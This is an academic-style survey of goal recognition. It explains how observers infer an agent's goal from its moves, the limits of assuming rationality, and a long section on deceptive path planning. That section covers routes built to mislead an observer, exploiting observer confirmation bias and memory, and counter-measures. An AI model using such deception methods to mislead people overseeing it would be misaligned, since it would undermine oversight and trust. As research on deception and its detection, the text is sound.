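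Almost anyone who saw the actor walk into the dead end would say it was trying to reach B, but the walk gives a cost-based observer no evidence for either goal, because each step to the right wastes two moves whichever goal the actor has. By the time the actor reaches the corner, its total cost has risen from 10 to 18 for A and from 12 to 20 for B. The cost difference is 8 in both cases, so the 2010 formula gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Changing β makes no difference, because it multiplies two equal numbers. Masters and Sardina's self-adjusting formula also gives 0.5.

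These formulas imply that an actor going to A is just as likely to enter the dead end by mistake as one going to B. An observer who knew about the actor's short search might instead expect it to enter the dead end with probability 0.7 if the goal is B, and 0.05 if the goal is A, to allow for the occasional slip. With equal priors, the probability of B after the actor enters the dead end is then 0.93. The mistake is good evidence of the goal because a planner's mistakes depend on its goal.

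*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives another example. An agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one. In a second maze, the orange star is no farther away, but finding the route to it takes a longer search, and the agent goes to the blue star. In a Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on how good the action is, not on how hard that is to discover. The two mazes differ only in how hard the search is, so the model predicts the same behaviour in both. An observer using the model can explain the difference only as chance or as a change in what the agent wants.

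Repeated mistakes also mislead an observer who assumes random error, a result that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) credits to Owain Evans and colleagues. Suppose a commuter takes a route that is two minutes slower than necessary because he has never worked out a better one. If the observer compares routes by travel time in minutes and sets β to 1, the 2010 formula gives this choice a likelihood of 0.12. If he takes the same route ten mornings in a row and the observer treats each morning as independent, the likelihood of all ten choices is about 1 in 1.7 billion. Almost any other explanation, such as a daily errand on the slower route, will then look better to the observer, even though a single failure to plan well would explain all ten mornings.

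So β is a reasonable model of mistakes that are independent of one another and of the actor's goal. A robot whose wheels occasionally slip makes mistakes of this kind, but a planner that stops searching too soon usually does not.

### Telling goals apart from bad planning

An observer who allows for bad planning must infer both what the actor wants and how it chooses actions given what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

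They describe what the actor wants by a reward function, which gives a score to every action in every situation. A policy specifies what the actor does in every situation. A planner, in their sense, is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy:

```
planner(reward function) = policy
```

An observer that already knows an actor's whole policy has nothing more to learn by watching. It still can't work out the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

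Consider an actor that always takes a shortest route to A, wherever it starts and wherever the walls are. At least four explanations fit:

| What the actor wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach A | As well as possible |
| To avoid reaching A | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes whichever move scores highest now |

The explanations in the table predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour cannot distinguish between them. This makes the problem worse than that of Garfield and the exploding refrigerator, where new behaviour could rule out the odd explanation.

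### Why simplicity does not help

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Scientists do this all the time, and it usually deals with results of the kind "anything could be true". Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can produce the policy by running one on the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
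2. "It follows a fixed routine" and "it wants to make exactly those moves" each consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines. "It wants A and plans well" is therefore about as simple as "it wants to avoid A and plans perversely".
4. A sensible explanation of a real person has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. This takes information that is not in the policy, so the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the silly ones.

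The last step is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is informal. In one cited experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the size of this effect for every product and every person. People also disagree about what is irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

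The theorem also depends on the programming language, because the length of a program varies between languages. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. This seems fair, since a language that made the sensible explanation short would already have that explanation built in.

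This matters more when the observer intends to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about an assistant that has no idea which reward function is correct. Whatever the assistant does, its loss compared with the best it could have done is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

### Replies to the identification problem

Cost-based goal recognition doesn't run into this problem, because the observer fixes the planner in advance. To see what this accomplishes, write the likelihood of a policy as a sum over planners:

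```
P(policy | reward function) =
    sum over planners of  P(policy | reward function, planner) × P(planner)
```

The observer needs a prior probability for each planner and can't get it from behaviour. A cost-based observer puts all the probability on planners that prefer low-cost plans. If it thought the actor was as likely to flee from its goal as to pursue it, it would learn nothing about the goal from a step left on the open grid, because fleeing from B looks much like heading for A.

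Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind normative. It concerns what the actor is likely to want, or what counts as planning reasonably well, and the observer can't derive it from observations. The principle of rationality is normative in this sense. The theorem is therefore an argument against dropping the principle without replacing it, but it doesn't show that actors are nearly optimal.

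A common objection is that people infer each other's goals every day, make allowances for each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of these assumptions. This may be how the models Gusmão and colleagues tested could rank goals without any stated rule about how the actor chooses. But the assumptions still came from people, not from the actor's behaviour.

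A more ambitious reply is that apparent irrationality may be the best use of limited computation. If so, an observer who knew an actor's limits could work out how it plans, much as one could work out the bounded-optimal program for the hospital robot. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that for humans it would require assuming that our goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The second objection is weaker for a robot, because its designers can say what they built it to do.

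The most practical reply is to watch the actor when its goal is known, learn how it plans, and use that knowledge later, when the goal is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work along these lines as promising. This is consistent with the theorem because the known goals are information that behaviour alone doesn't contain. The observer also has to assume that the actor plans the same way on both occasions.

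### Actors that search for a limited time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the nearly optimal actor with one that plans a little at a time. Their actor draws a random search budget, the maximum number of situations it will examine. It then searches, follows its partial plan to the most promising situation it found, and plans again from there. The search is also slightly random, so the actor doesn't always examine the best-looking option first.

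The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the actor moves, the hypotheses that predicted the move gain weight. The observer extends a partial plan only when the actor reaches its end, which saves time because the observer never needs a complete plan for every goal. In a maze with doors, keys and three coloured gems, the observer took about 3 seconds to start. A comparison method, which assumed random errors and tried to work out the best action in every situation, took 3,326 seconds.

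The model can also explain plans that fail. In one example, the actor uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. The 2010 method would then rule out the blue gem as the goal, because no plan that includes the mistake reaches it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer infers that the actor wanted the blue gem and planned badly. Over ten sequences of moves, six of them wasteful or unsuccessful, the observer's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements of eight people. A version of the random-error method had a correlation of only 0.51, even though it was given in advance the situations the actor would pass through.

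The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. After three quarters of the actor's moves in the gem maze, the limited-search observer ranked the true goal first in 74% of problems, and the comparison method did so in 33%, no better than chance. But the comparison method had not finished its calculations, so its score doesn't show that random error was the wrong assumption. When given the actor's path in advance, the comparison method reached 80%, and it was also ahead at the same stage in the other three domains. This version is useless in practice because it needs the path in advance, but its scores suggest that much of the limited-search observer's advantage comes from needing less computation.

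Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested what happens when the observer has the wrong theory of the actor's limits, which is the main worry about modelling those limits. On moves made by five people, whose planning methods were unknown, the observer's accuracy after three quarters of the moves was 79% in the gem maze and 73% on block-stacking problems. On simulated block-stackers, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the actor used a much cruder way of estimating its distance from the goal. Some of this fall was unavoidable, because the cruder actor behaved more randomly. A rough theory of an actor's limits can evidently be useful, as long as it is not too inaccurate.

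### Inferring how far an actor looks ahead

Jacob and colleagues infer an actor's search budget from its behaviour. They consider algorithms that can stop at any time and still give an answer, such as a search that goes one step deeper on each round. Computing what an actor would do with a budget of 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget. The observer can therefore use the computation needed for the largest budget to compare all 20 and see which best fits the actor's behaviour.

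They first tested this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these numbers almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's rate parameter, β, did not differ significantly between the agents, so on this evidence it doesn't measure how far ahead an actor plans. But the test favours the new method, because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents' behaviour with the same model they then fitted to it.

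The differences were much smaller in data from people. In one game, a player describes a colour so that a partner can pick it out from three. With a separate budget fitted for each level of player skill, the method identified the colour in 84.0% of rounds, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. With a separate budget for each level of difficulty, it identified the colour in 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann model. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves. A rival model that also searched ahead, but explained differences between players in another way, predicted 43.8%.

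The inferred budgets were more informative. In chess, they were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move, as one would expect. Knowing an actor's budget could help someone assist them, since a person who looks only a few steps ahead may need just one hint at the start. But the chess results provide little evidence about inferring goals, because every player had the same goal of winning.

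### Pauses as evidence

An actor's thinking time also gives information about its planning. *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) describes a Sokoban player who stops beside a box. One push to the left would bring the box to A, while getting it to B means pushing it away and then back. The player's moves so far fit both goals equally well, but a long pause suggests B, because a single push needs little planning.

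Their method predicts how long the actor would think at each step if it had a given goal, and compares the prediction with the actual pause. The predictions come from a simulated planner that looks ahead until one option seems clearly better than the others, so the planner takes longest when the two best options are nearly equal.

Zhang (2024), in *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines*, reports a test of this on recordings of people playing Sokoban, with four possible goals in each problem. The method gave the true goal an average rank of 1.75 when it used thinking times and 2.5 when it used only moves. Random guessing would also average 2.5, so in these problems the moves alone were no help and the improvement came entirely from the thinking times. The test shows that thinking times can help when moves do not, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise.

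Pauses are weak evidence in other situations. In the later Sokoban experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people took 6.8 seconds on average when they chose between two good paths, and 5.9 seconds when there was only one. A single pause could easily differ by a second for unrelated reasons. Timing also helps less when the simulated planner plans differently from the actor. The planner in the later experiment took about 36 steps to detect that a puzzle was impossible, more than twice as many as people did, even though Zhang and colleagues had designed it to imitate people.

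### Learning how an actor behaves

GRAIL, the imitation method of Elhadad and colleagues, applies the practical reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Its recordings include the agent's goal, so the observer can learn what the agent does when pursuing a given goal without a theory of how it plans and without deciding which of its actions are mistakes.

Their results show when this is worth doing. The table gives F1 scores (maximum 1) for the simplest version of GRAIL, which just copies the recorded actions, and for an older method that learns optimal behaviour for each goal. The wasteful agent turned round on the spot before every action, and the efficient agent took a shortest path.

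| Goals | Path seen | Wasteful agent, older method | Wasteful agent, GRAIL | Efficient agent, older method | Efficient agent, GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

With the wasteful agent, the older method's lead of 0.03 in the first row means little, because each score averages only ten tasks and the results varied widely. GRAIL's lead in the last row is much larger. With the efficient agent, the older method beat this version of GRAIL in all nine of Elhadad and colleagues' conditions, including four that the table leaves out, although a more elaborate version of GRAIL beat the older method when there were six goals. Assuming optimal behaviour helps an observer when the assumption is true, but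 hurts more when it is false and there are many possible goals.

GRAIL's advantage was greatest when the agent was efficient but had a favourite route, like the woman who always walks to the shop through the park. With two possible goals and between 20% and 40% of the path visible, every version of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. The older method scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing.

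None of these agents made the mistakes of a limited planner. Turning round before every action is a fixed habit that does not depend on how hard the problem is. In another test, Elhadad and colleagues added random noise to the movements of a simulated robot arm, which is close to the kind of error that β describes. GRAIL did well there too, but neither test included an agent that stopped searching too soon and walked into a dead end.

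Copying may also work less well than a theory of planning when the environment changes. If somebody moves the wall on the grid, old recordings may no longer show what the actor will do, and Elhadad and colleagues say they have not studied such changes. An observer who knows that the actor looks three moves ahead can still work out which dead ends it will enter on the new map. The observer could use recordings to estimate how many moves ahead the actor looks, as Jacob and colleagues do, and then apply that estimate in places the actor has never been.

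## How an actor deceives an observer who assumes rationality

In the cases so far, the observer went wrong because the actor had unusual costs, pursued a goal the observer hadn't listed, or planned poorly. An actor can also cause such mistakes on purpose. If it knows how the observer turns costs into probabilities, it can calculate what the observer would believe after each possible move and choose its moves partly for the beliefs they produce.

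*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) developed this idea for movement across a map. In its example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations while an enemy watches, ready to send an assassin once he knows which one. Because the plain exponential formula does not depend on the path taken so far, the convoy's planners can calculate before it sets out what the enemy will believe when the convoy is at any point on the map.

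Theorists of deception such as Barton Whaley distinguish *simulation*, which is showing something false, from *dissimulation*, which is hiding something true. Masters and Sardina define both by the probabilities the observer assigns to the actor's possible goals. An actor simulates at any point where the observer rates some false goal as more probable than the true one. It dissimulates at any point where some false goal is at least as probable, so a tie counts. If the convoy simulates successfully, the assassin goes to the wrong place. If it only produces a tie, the enemy doesn't know where to send him but may still guess correctly.

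### Two routes to B

Suppose the actor on the open nine-by-seven grid is going to B and wants to mislead an observer who thinks it may be going to A or B. The observer gives A and B equal priors and uses the plain exponential with β = 1. In the diagram, the route marked `h` goes up six cells and then right four, and the route marked `f` goes left three, up six and right seven. The routes meet at `L` and share the cells marked `+`.

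```
row 6    A  f  f  f  L  +  +  +  B
row 5    .  f  .  .  h  .  .  .  .
row 4    .  f  .  .  h  .  .  .  .
row 3    .  f  .  .  h  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  f  .  .  h  .  .  .  .
row 1    .  f  .  .  h  .  .  .  .
row 0    .  f  f  f  S  .  .  .  .
column   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

The first route hides the goal by following column 4 for the first six moves. Every cell in that column is equally far from A and B, so the observer gives each goal a probability of 0.5 during those moves. The whole route takes 10 moves, the fewest needed to reach B, so hiding the goal doesn't make the actor's route any longer.

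On the second route, the actor appears to head for a false goal, A. The observer's probability for A rises to 0.88 after one step left, 0.98 after two and 0.998 after three, and stays there while the actor climbs column 1. When the actor turns right along the top row, the probability falls back through the same values, and A and B are equally likely again at (4,6). One step later, the observer favours B.

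| | Up, then right | Left, up, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 16 |
| Highest probability of A | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Where the observer last fails to favour B | (4,6) | (4,6) |
| Moves left to B from there | 4 | 4 |

The actor's six extra moves leave the observer confidently wrong instead of undecided, but they don't get it any closer to B before the observer finds out.

### The last deceptive point

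Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer rates the true goal strictly above every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. A route's last deceptive point is its final deceptive step, which is (4,6) on both routes here.

They locate this point by how far the actor still has to go. Suppose one route stops being deceptive after 312 steps with 200 left, and another after 203 steps with 10 left. The first deceives for longer, but the second gets the actor much nearer its goal before the deception ends. An actor could also deceive for as long as it liked by walking in circles. So their measure, path completion, is the optimal cost from the start to the goal minus the optimal cost from the present position to the goal. At (4,6) this is 10 − 4 = 6, whichever route the actor took.

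They also give a formula for how near the goal a deceptive step can be:

```
radius = (cost from true goal to false goal
          + cost from start to true goal
          − cost from start to false goal) / 2
```

If B is the true goal and A is the false one, this is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4, which agrees with the grid. If there are several false goals, the smallest result applies.

No route, however long, can beat this limit. Because A and B are equally far from the start, the observer favours B whenever the actor is closer to B than to A. A and B are 8 moves apart, so the actor's distances from them must add up to at least 8. If the actor is fewer than 4 moves from B, it must be more than 4 from A, and the observer therefore favours B. The general argument requires the distance between two places to be the same in both directions, which the carpeted grid, for example, does not guarantee. On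 some maps, no cell lies at exactly the calculated distance, so the observer finds out a little earlier.

The formula also shows which false goals are most useful. If the true goal is M, directly above the start at (4,6), and the false goal is B, the radius is (4 + 6 − 10) / 2 = 0. M is on the way to B, so the actor can walk straight up to M and the observer will have no reason to prefer M to B until the actor stops. This works only against the simpler baseline, because the 2010 formula ranks M above B from the first step.

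### Strategies and their cost

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a deceptive route. The simplest goes all the way to a false goal and then on to the true one, with a path cost of 18 on the grid. Its weakness is that a person who sees the actor walk through A without stopping will conclude that it was never going to A. The formula doesn't account for this, so it still favours A for the next three steps.

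The second strategy takes a shortest path to a target cell at the edge of the radius, such as (4,6), and then goes to the true goal. On a more complicated map, the path to the target may pass through places where the true goal is already the most probable. The third strategy discourages this by making the route planner overestimate the distance to the target from positions closer to the true goal than to the false one. The fourth removes every truthful cell from the map before looking for a path to the target.

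They tested the strategies on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three false goals to each problem at random. The table gives the average cost of each route and the percentage of routes that were still deceptive at various fractions of the way to the radius.

| Strategy | Cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
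| Through a false goal | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shortest path to the target cell | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 62 | 74 |
| The same, discouraging truthful cells | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| The same, removing truthful cells | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The method in the last row scores perfectly because it removes every cell where the test could have failed. Its routes were about 15% longer than the shortest path, compared with 74% longer for routes through a false goal. Planning took nearly 7,000 times as long as planning an ordinary path, mainly because the program calculated the probabilities as it went. Preparing a map of them in advance would remove most of that delay.

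In the first row, 40% of ordinary shortest paths were deceptive halfway to the radius, although nobody had tried to deceive. So an observer who has been misled can't infer from that alone that the actor meant to mislead.

The observer in these tests was a formula, not a person. For evidence about real deceivers, Masters and Sardina cite a study by Jian and colleagues, who asked people to imagine they were under surveillance and draw a route that did not give away its destination. The drawings contained 38 recognisable strategies, including heading straight for a decoy. Masters and Sardina also describe robots built by Shim and Arkin that behave like squirrels hoarding food. When these robots thought a competitor was watching, they visited empty stores as well as full ones, and they kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not use this tactic.

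The method depends on a naive observer, one who never suspects deception. Masters and Sardina think this is reasonable for a first or only encounter, but they expect an observer who meets the same actor repeatedly to adapt. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

### Observers who hold on to a false belief

The limit of four moves from B assumes that the observer calculates perfectly and remembers everything. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) replaces this observer with a more human one. Its model is deliberately worse at finding the true goal, because it is meant to help a deceiver predict what a person will believe.

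Masters and colleagues first change how the observer's priors are set. Most methods return to the original priors after each new observation. In the new model, the probabilities after one observation become the priors for the next. When they tried this on Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 example, with six goals on an 11-by-11 grid, the observer now rated a false goal above the true one even after the agent had arrived.

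This method counts the same evidence repeatedly, although they present it as a more careful treatment of priors. Multiplying the old probabilities by the likelihood of only the latest move would give the same answer as calculating from all the moves at once. The new model multiplies the old probabilities by the likelihood of every move in its memory, so a first step left is counted again after each later move.

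If the actor takes the longer route to B and β is 1, an observer who counts this way thinks A is hundreds of trillions of times as probable as B when the actor is standing on B. It would have to see the actor there five more times before it considered B more likely. Against this observer, the six extra moves do delay discovery. Going up and then right gains the actor nothing extra, because the observer never forms a false belief that could persist.

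Masters and colleagues also let β vary with the observer's confidence. It is 1 when the latest move is on an optimal path to the goal the observer already favours, and it falls when the move is not:

```
β = e^(progress towards the favoured goal − cost of the move)
```

A step towards A makes one unit of progress at a cost of one, so β is e^0 = 1. A step away makes −1 unit of progress, so β is e^−2, or about 0.14. So once the observer favours A, evidence against A counts for about a seventh as much as evidence for it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

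In one example, an actor zigzags between goals 3 and 1 before ending at goal 2. With the ordinary method, which fixes β at 0.1, the estimate of the actor's goal keeps changing, and goal 2 has a probability of 0.49 when the actor arrives. The new model gives goal 3 a probability of 0.96 both at the fifth observation and at the end. Some of this difference comes from β, which reaches 1 in the new model, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the observer's bias.

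There is a little evidence that people behave like this. Masters and colleagues point out that participants in Vered and colleagues' experiment ruled goals out too quickly, settled on one too soon and kept believing in it when the probabilities should have turned against it. They suggest that repeatedly updating priors may partly explain this. Nobody has yet tested whether their formula predicts how long such a belief lasts.

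### Attention, memory and stage magic

The model also limits what the observer notices. If several events happen at once, the observer records only the one with the highest product of magnitude and relevance. Magnitude is how noticeable the event is, so an explosion scores higher than a cough. Relevance is high if the event fits an efficient plan for some goal, given what the observer already remembers.

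An actor can exploit the assumption of rationality to influence both what an observer notices and how the observer interprets it. In one example, an actor heading for goal 2 takes an inefficient route and, at each step, stages a false event on an optimal path to goal 3. The false events have a relevance of 1, while the first two real ones score 0.80 and 0.60, because the observer treats inefficient behaviour as less relevant. If all the events are equally noticeable, the observer records only the false ones, and after three steps it gives goal 3 a probability of 0.99.

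*Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) explains these ideas through stage tricks. Penn and Teller perform the cups and balls with transparent cups. Penn takes three balls from under a cup and juggles them, and when someone lifts the cup, there is a baseball underneath. The audience could have seen the baseball go in, but the juggling was more noticeable.

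In the bullet catch, a magician handles a cardboard sleeve, a container of pens, a wine glass and a silver plate, apparently for good reasons. The audience sees him handle them but soon forgets it. The model imitates this forgetting by making memories fade at every step, and faster when they seem less relevant. In a third trick, the magician twice throws a ball in the air and catches it, then only pretends to throw it. Most people report seeing it leave his hand, because after the first two throws they expect another.

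Forgetting can also change where the observer thinks the journey began, and every cost difference depends on the starting point. Masters and colleagues describe this as solving the wrong problem. Forgetting doesn't always help the deceiver, though. Suppose the actor takes the longer route to B, and an observer with equal priors remembers only the last three moves. When the actor reaches (4,6), those moves have all led directly away from A, so this observer gives B a probability of 0.998, while an observer with a perfect memory is still undecided.

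Masters and colleagues combine these effects in a game called MindTrails. One player places coloured tokens on a board, trying to join two of several fixed points with a line of red ones. The opponent tries to work out which two points and block the way. The tokens lie face down once placed, so the opponent must remember their colours. The first player can put red tokens in the wrong place and later reveal them as if by accident.

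After two turns of a sample game with six candidate pairs, the ordinary method gave the true pair the highest probability, 0.21. The extended model gave the true pair 0.16 and a false one 0.30. These figures come from a worked calculation with no human players, and even the ordinary method was only slightly above the one-in-six chance of a random guess. Magic tricks are better evidence that the weaknesses are real. They reliably fool even audiences who know that the magician is trying to deceive them.

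### When the observer can intervene

An observer who can only watch does not harm the actor by correctly inferring its goal. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer who can also intervene, for example by blocking a passage. This observer chooses the intervention that it expects to hinder the actor most, given its current beliefs about the actor's goal.

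Suppose A and B each have a door on the open grid. After the actor's sixth move, the observer locks one door, which adds 10 moves for anyone going there. It locks the door of the more probable goal, or chooses at random if both are equally probable.

| Route to B | Cost before any delay | Probability of A after six moves | Door locked | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four, up six | 10 | 0.0003 | B | 20 |
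| Up six, right four | 10 | 0.50 | Either | 15 |
| Left one, up six, right five | 12 | 0.88 | A | 12 |
| Left three, up six, right seven | 16 | 0.998 | A | 16 |

The actor's best route includes only one misleading step. That step makes A probable enough for the observer to lock the wrong door. Making the observer more confident would use extra moves without changing what the observer does.

Suttle and colleagues give the actor two possible objectives, which in this example can be measured in added moves. The first is to minimise the moves that the observer's chosen intervention would actually add to the path to the true goal, which favours the single false step. The second is to minimise the largest number of moves the observer expects any intervention to add. This favours the tie in column 4, where the observer expects to add only 5 moves whichever door it locks.

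The researchers compared both new planners with older deceptive planners and a cautious planner that prepares for the worst intervention, using two small grids. On the first grid, the older planners often just took the shortest path. On the second, they detoured towards false goals that the observer couldn't obstruct anyway. The new planners did best when the observer intervened during the "critical deception window", when a small move can change the observer's mind and the observer's choice can greatly affect the actor's cost. This window was steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and 19 to 30 on the second. Within the window, the cautious planner was sometimes about as good, and from step 27 on the second grid an older planner that kept its goal ambiguous did better. Outside the window, the results were mixed. Two hand-made grids are too few to show how common such windows are.

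### Several actors working together

Actors in a group can divide the work of deception among themselves. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) describes a planner in which each actor looks a few steps ahead, scores its options by their progress towards the true goal and their value as deception, and chooses one at random, with better-scoring options more likely to be chosen. The probabilities come from the same Boltzmann distribution that observers use to interpret behaviour. For a group, the planner scores combinations of the members' moves, so it can include shared limits and joint tactics.

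In one simulation, two actors shared 1,500 units of movement and could use 450 of them for deception. When the same movement used four times as many units for one actor as for the other, the actor that used fewer units made the larger detours. In another simulation, each of two pairs of robots carried a rigid bar. One pair went directly to Door A, while the other headed for Door A and then turned to Door B.

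A third simulation represents a volleyball attack. The planner penalises any arrangement except one in which three runners threaten the wrong side of the net and one keeps a path open on the correct side. It doesn't assign these roles to particular runners, so the lone runner can change as the players move. An observer who assumed that all four runners were going to the same place would have good reason to pick the wrong side.

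Fang and colleagues report group routes that have the intended shapes, but they did not calculate what an observer of a whole group would conclude, and their observer is still passive. Their results therefore show that groups can coordinate such movements, but not how much more deceptive a group is than a single actor. Planning also becomes harder as the group grows, because the number of combinations of choices rises exponentially with the number of actors if every member's choice affects every other's score.

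### Making a goal clear

The calculation that helps a deceiver also helps an actor that wants people to understand it. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, score a route's legibility by averaging the probability the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with earlier moments counting for more. Illegibility is 1 minus this score. Applying the same weighting to the grid, move by move, gives these results for an actor going to B:

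| Route to B | Cost | Legibility | Illegibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right four, up six | 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Up six, right four | 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Left three, up six, right seven | 16 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The illegibility score is much higher when the observer believes in the wrong goal than when the observer finds the goals equally likely, so Yammanuru and colleagues define a separate score for ambiguity. They also describe a decoy strategy, which plans the most legible route for the wrong goal but ends at the actor's real goal.

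Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish legible movement, which helps an observer infer the goal, from predictable movement, which someone who already knows the goal would expect. A robot arm reaching for the left of two bottles moves most predictably in a straight line. It is more legible if it first swings out to the left, away from the other bottle, because that movement would make little sense if it were reaching for the one on the right. Their experiments confirmed that the two aims can conflict.

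Exaggeration also works only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's movement could depart from the expected one. Within that limit, exaggeration helped people with no experience of the robot understand its intentions. Beyond it, people found the movement confusing and were less confident that they knew the robot's goal. A cost-based formula with normalised probabilities would not capture this effect.

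The extra length needed to make a plan more legible varies greatly from task to task. In tests by Persiani and Hellström with no penalty for longer plans, legibility on a set of campus problems rose by 32% with plans 10% longer. On block-stacking problems, it rose by 144%, but the plans were more than six times as long. Some of these plans contained loops of actions that kept raising the score. A likely cause is that the score was an average over every step, so an actor could raise it by continuing to move after its goal was already clear. With a strong penalty for length, the plans became efficient again and the legibility gains fell to 8% or less.

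An actor that wants to make its goal clear can have to take a harder route if the observer's map is inaccurate. In Persiani and Hellström's rescue example, a robot searches a building while its commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot's most legible route crosses rough ground, because a detour would look to the commander like a move towards a different room. A deceiver also has to allow for what the observer thinks a rational actor would avoid. If the observer thinks the floor is wet and the deceiver doesn't know this, a step meant as a false clue may look like an ordinary way of keeping dry.

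Some actors have to be clear to one observer and obscure to another. Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a motive between −1 and 1 and a region it can see, then look for a route that is legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones. The actor can save its revealing movements for places that only friendly observers can see. It can also avoid a hostile observer's view, which is often an efficient way to stay ambiguous, or walk through that view in the wrong direction. But if a friendly and a hostile observer watch the same cells and use the same formula, any step that informs one also informs the other.

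## Observers that expect deception

An agent can make a naive observer lock the wrong door by taking a single misleading step to the left. Suspicion protects an observer from such tricks, but it also means the observer learns less from honest behaviour.

### Wasted effort as a warning

Masters and Sardina suggest that if their rationality measure lowers an observer's confidence below a chosen level, the observer could treat this as a sign of possible deception. The table follows an actor on the 16-move route to B (three left, six up, seven right).

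| Moves made | Position | Rationality measure | Probability of A | Moves left to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (1,6) | 1 | 0.998 | 7 |
| 10 | (2,6) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 6 |
| 11 | (3,6) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 5 |
| 12 | (4,6) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 4 |

For nine moves, the actor follows an optimal plan for A, so the measure stays at 1 while the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. By the time the measure falls to 0.63, the observer already considers A and B equally likely. Raising an alarm at the first wasted move would give the observer two moves' more warning, but it would also cause false alarms whenever someone simply took a wrong turn.

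The measure never falls on the route that hides the goal by going straight up column 4, because that route is optimal for B. The measure doesn't help with the locked doors either, because it is 1 on all four of the routes compared earlier when the observer chooses a door after the sixth move. The warning can therefore detect an actor that has already wasted effort whichever goal it has, but not one that is still on its way to a decoy or can hide its goal without extra effort.

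The results were no better in a test on people. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, Le, Singh and Miller (2021) asked 30 people to steer a vehicle across a series of maps. When participants chose routes to mislead an observer, a cost-based formula gave the true goal an average probability of 0.35. Adding the rationality measure changed this to 0.34. Le and colleagues point out that flattening the probabilities across the possible goals can't identify the true one.

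### Changing the environment

An observer who controls the environment can make deception harder in advance through goal recognition design. The observer looks for a small change, such as a new barrier, that forces actors to reveal their goals sooner.

*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) measures the problem by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of moves an actor can make while its behaviour still fits a permitted plan for more than one goal. Each actor has a budget of extra moves, and a plan is permitted if it exceeds the optimal plan by no more than that budget. In a special case called bounded deception, only actors going to one sensitive goal have a budget, and they use it to follow an optimal path to some other goal.

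Suppose B is the sensitive goal on the open nine-by-seven grid, and the designer blocks the move up from S. Every actor must now move left or right first, but neither goal takes more steps to reach.

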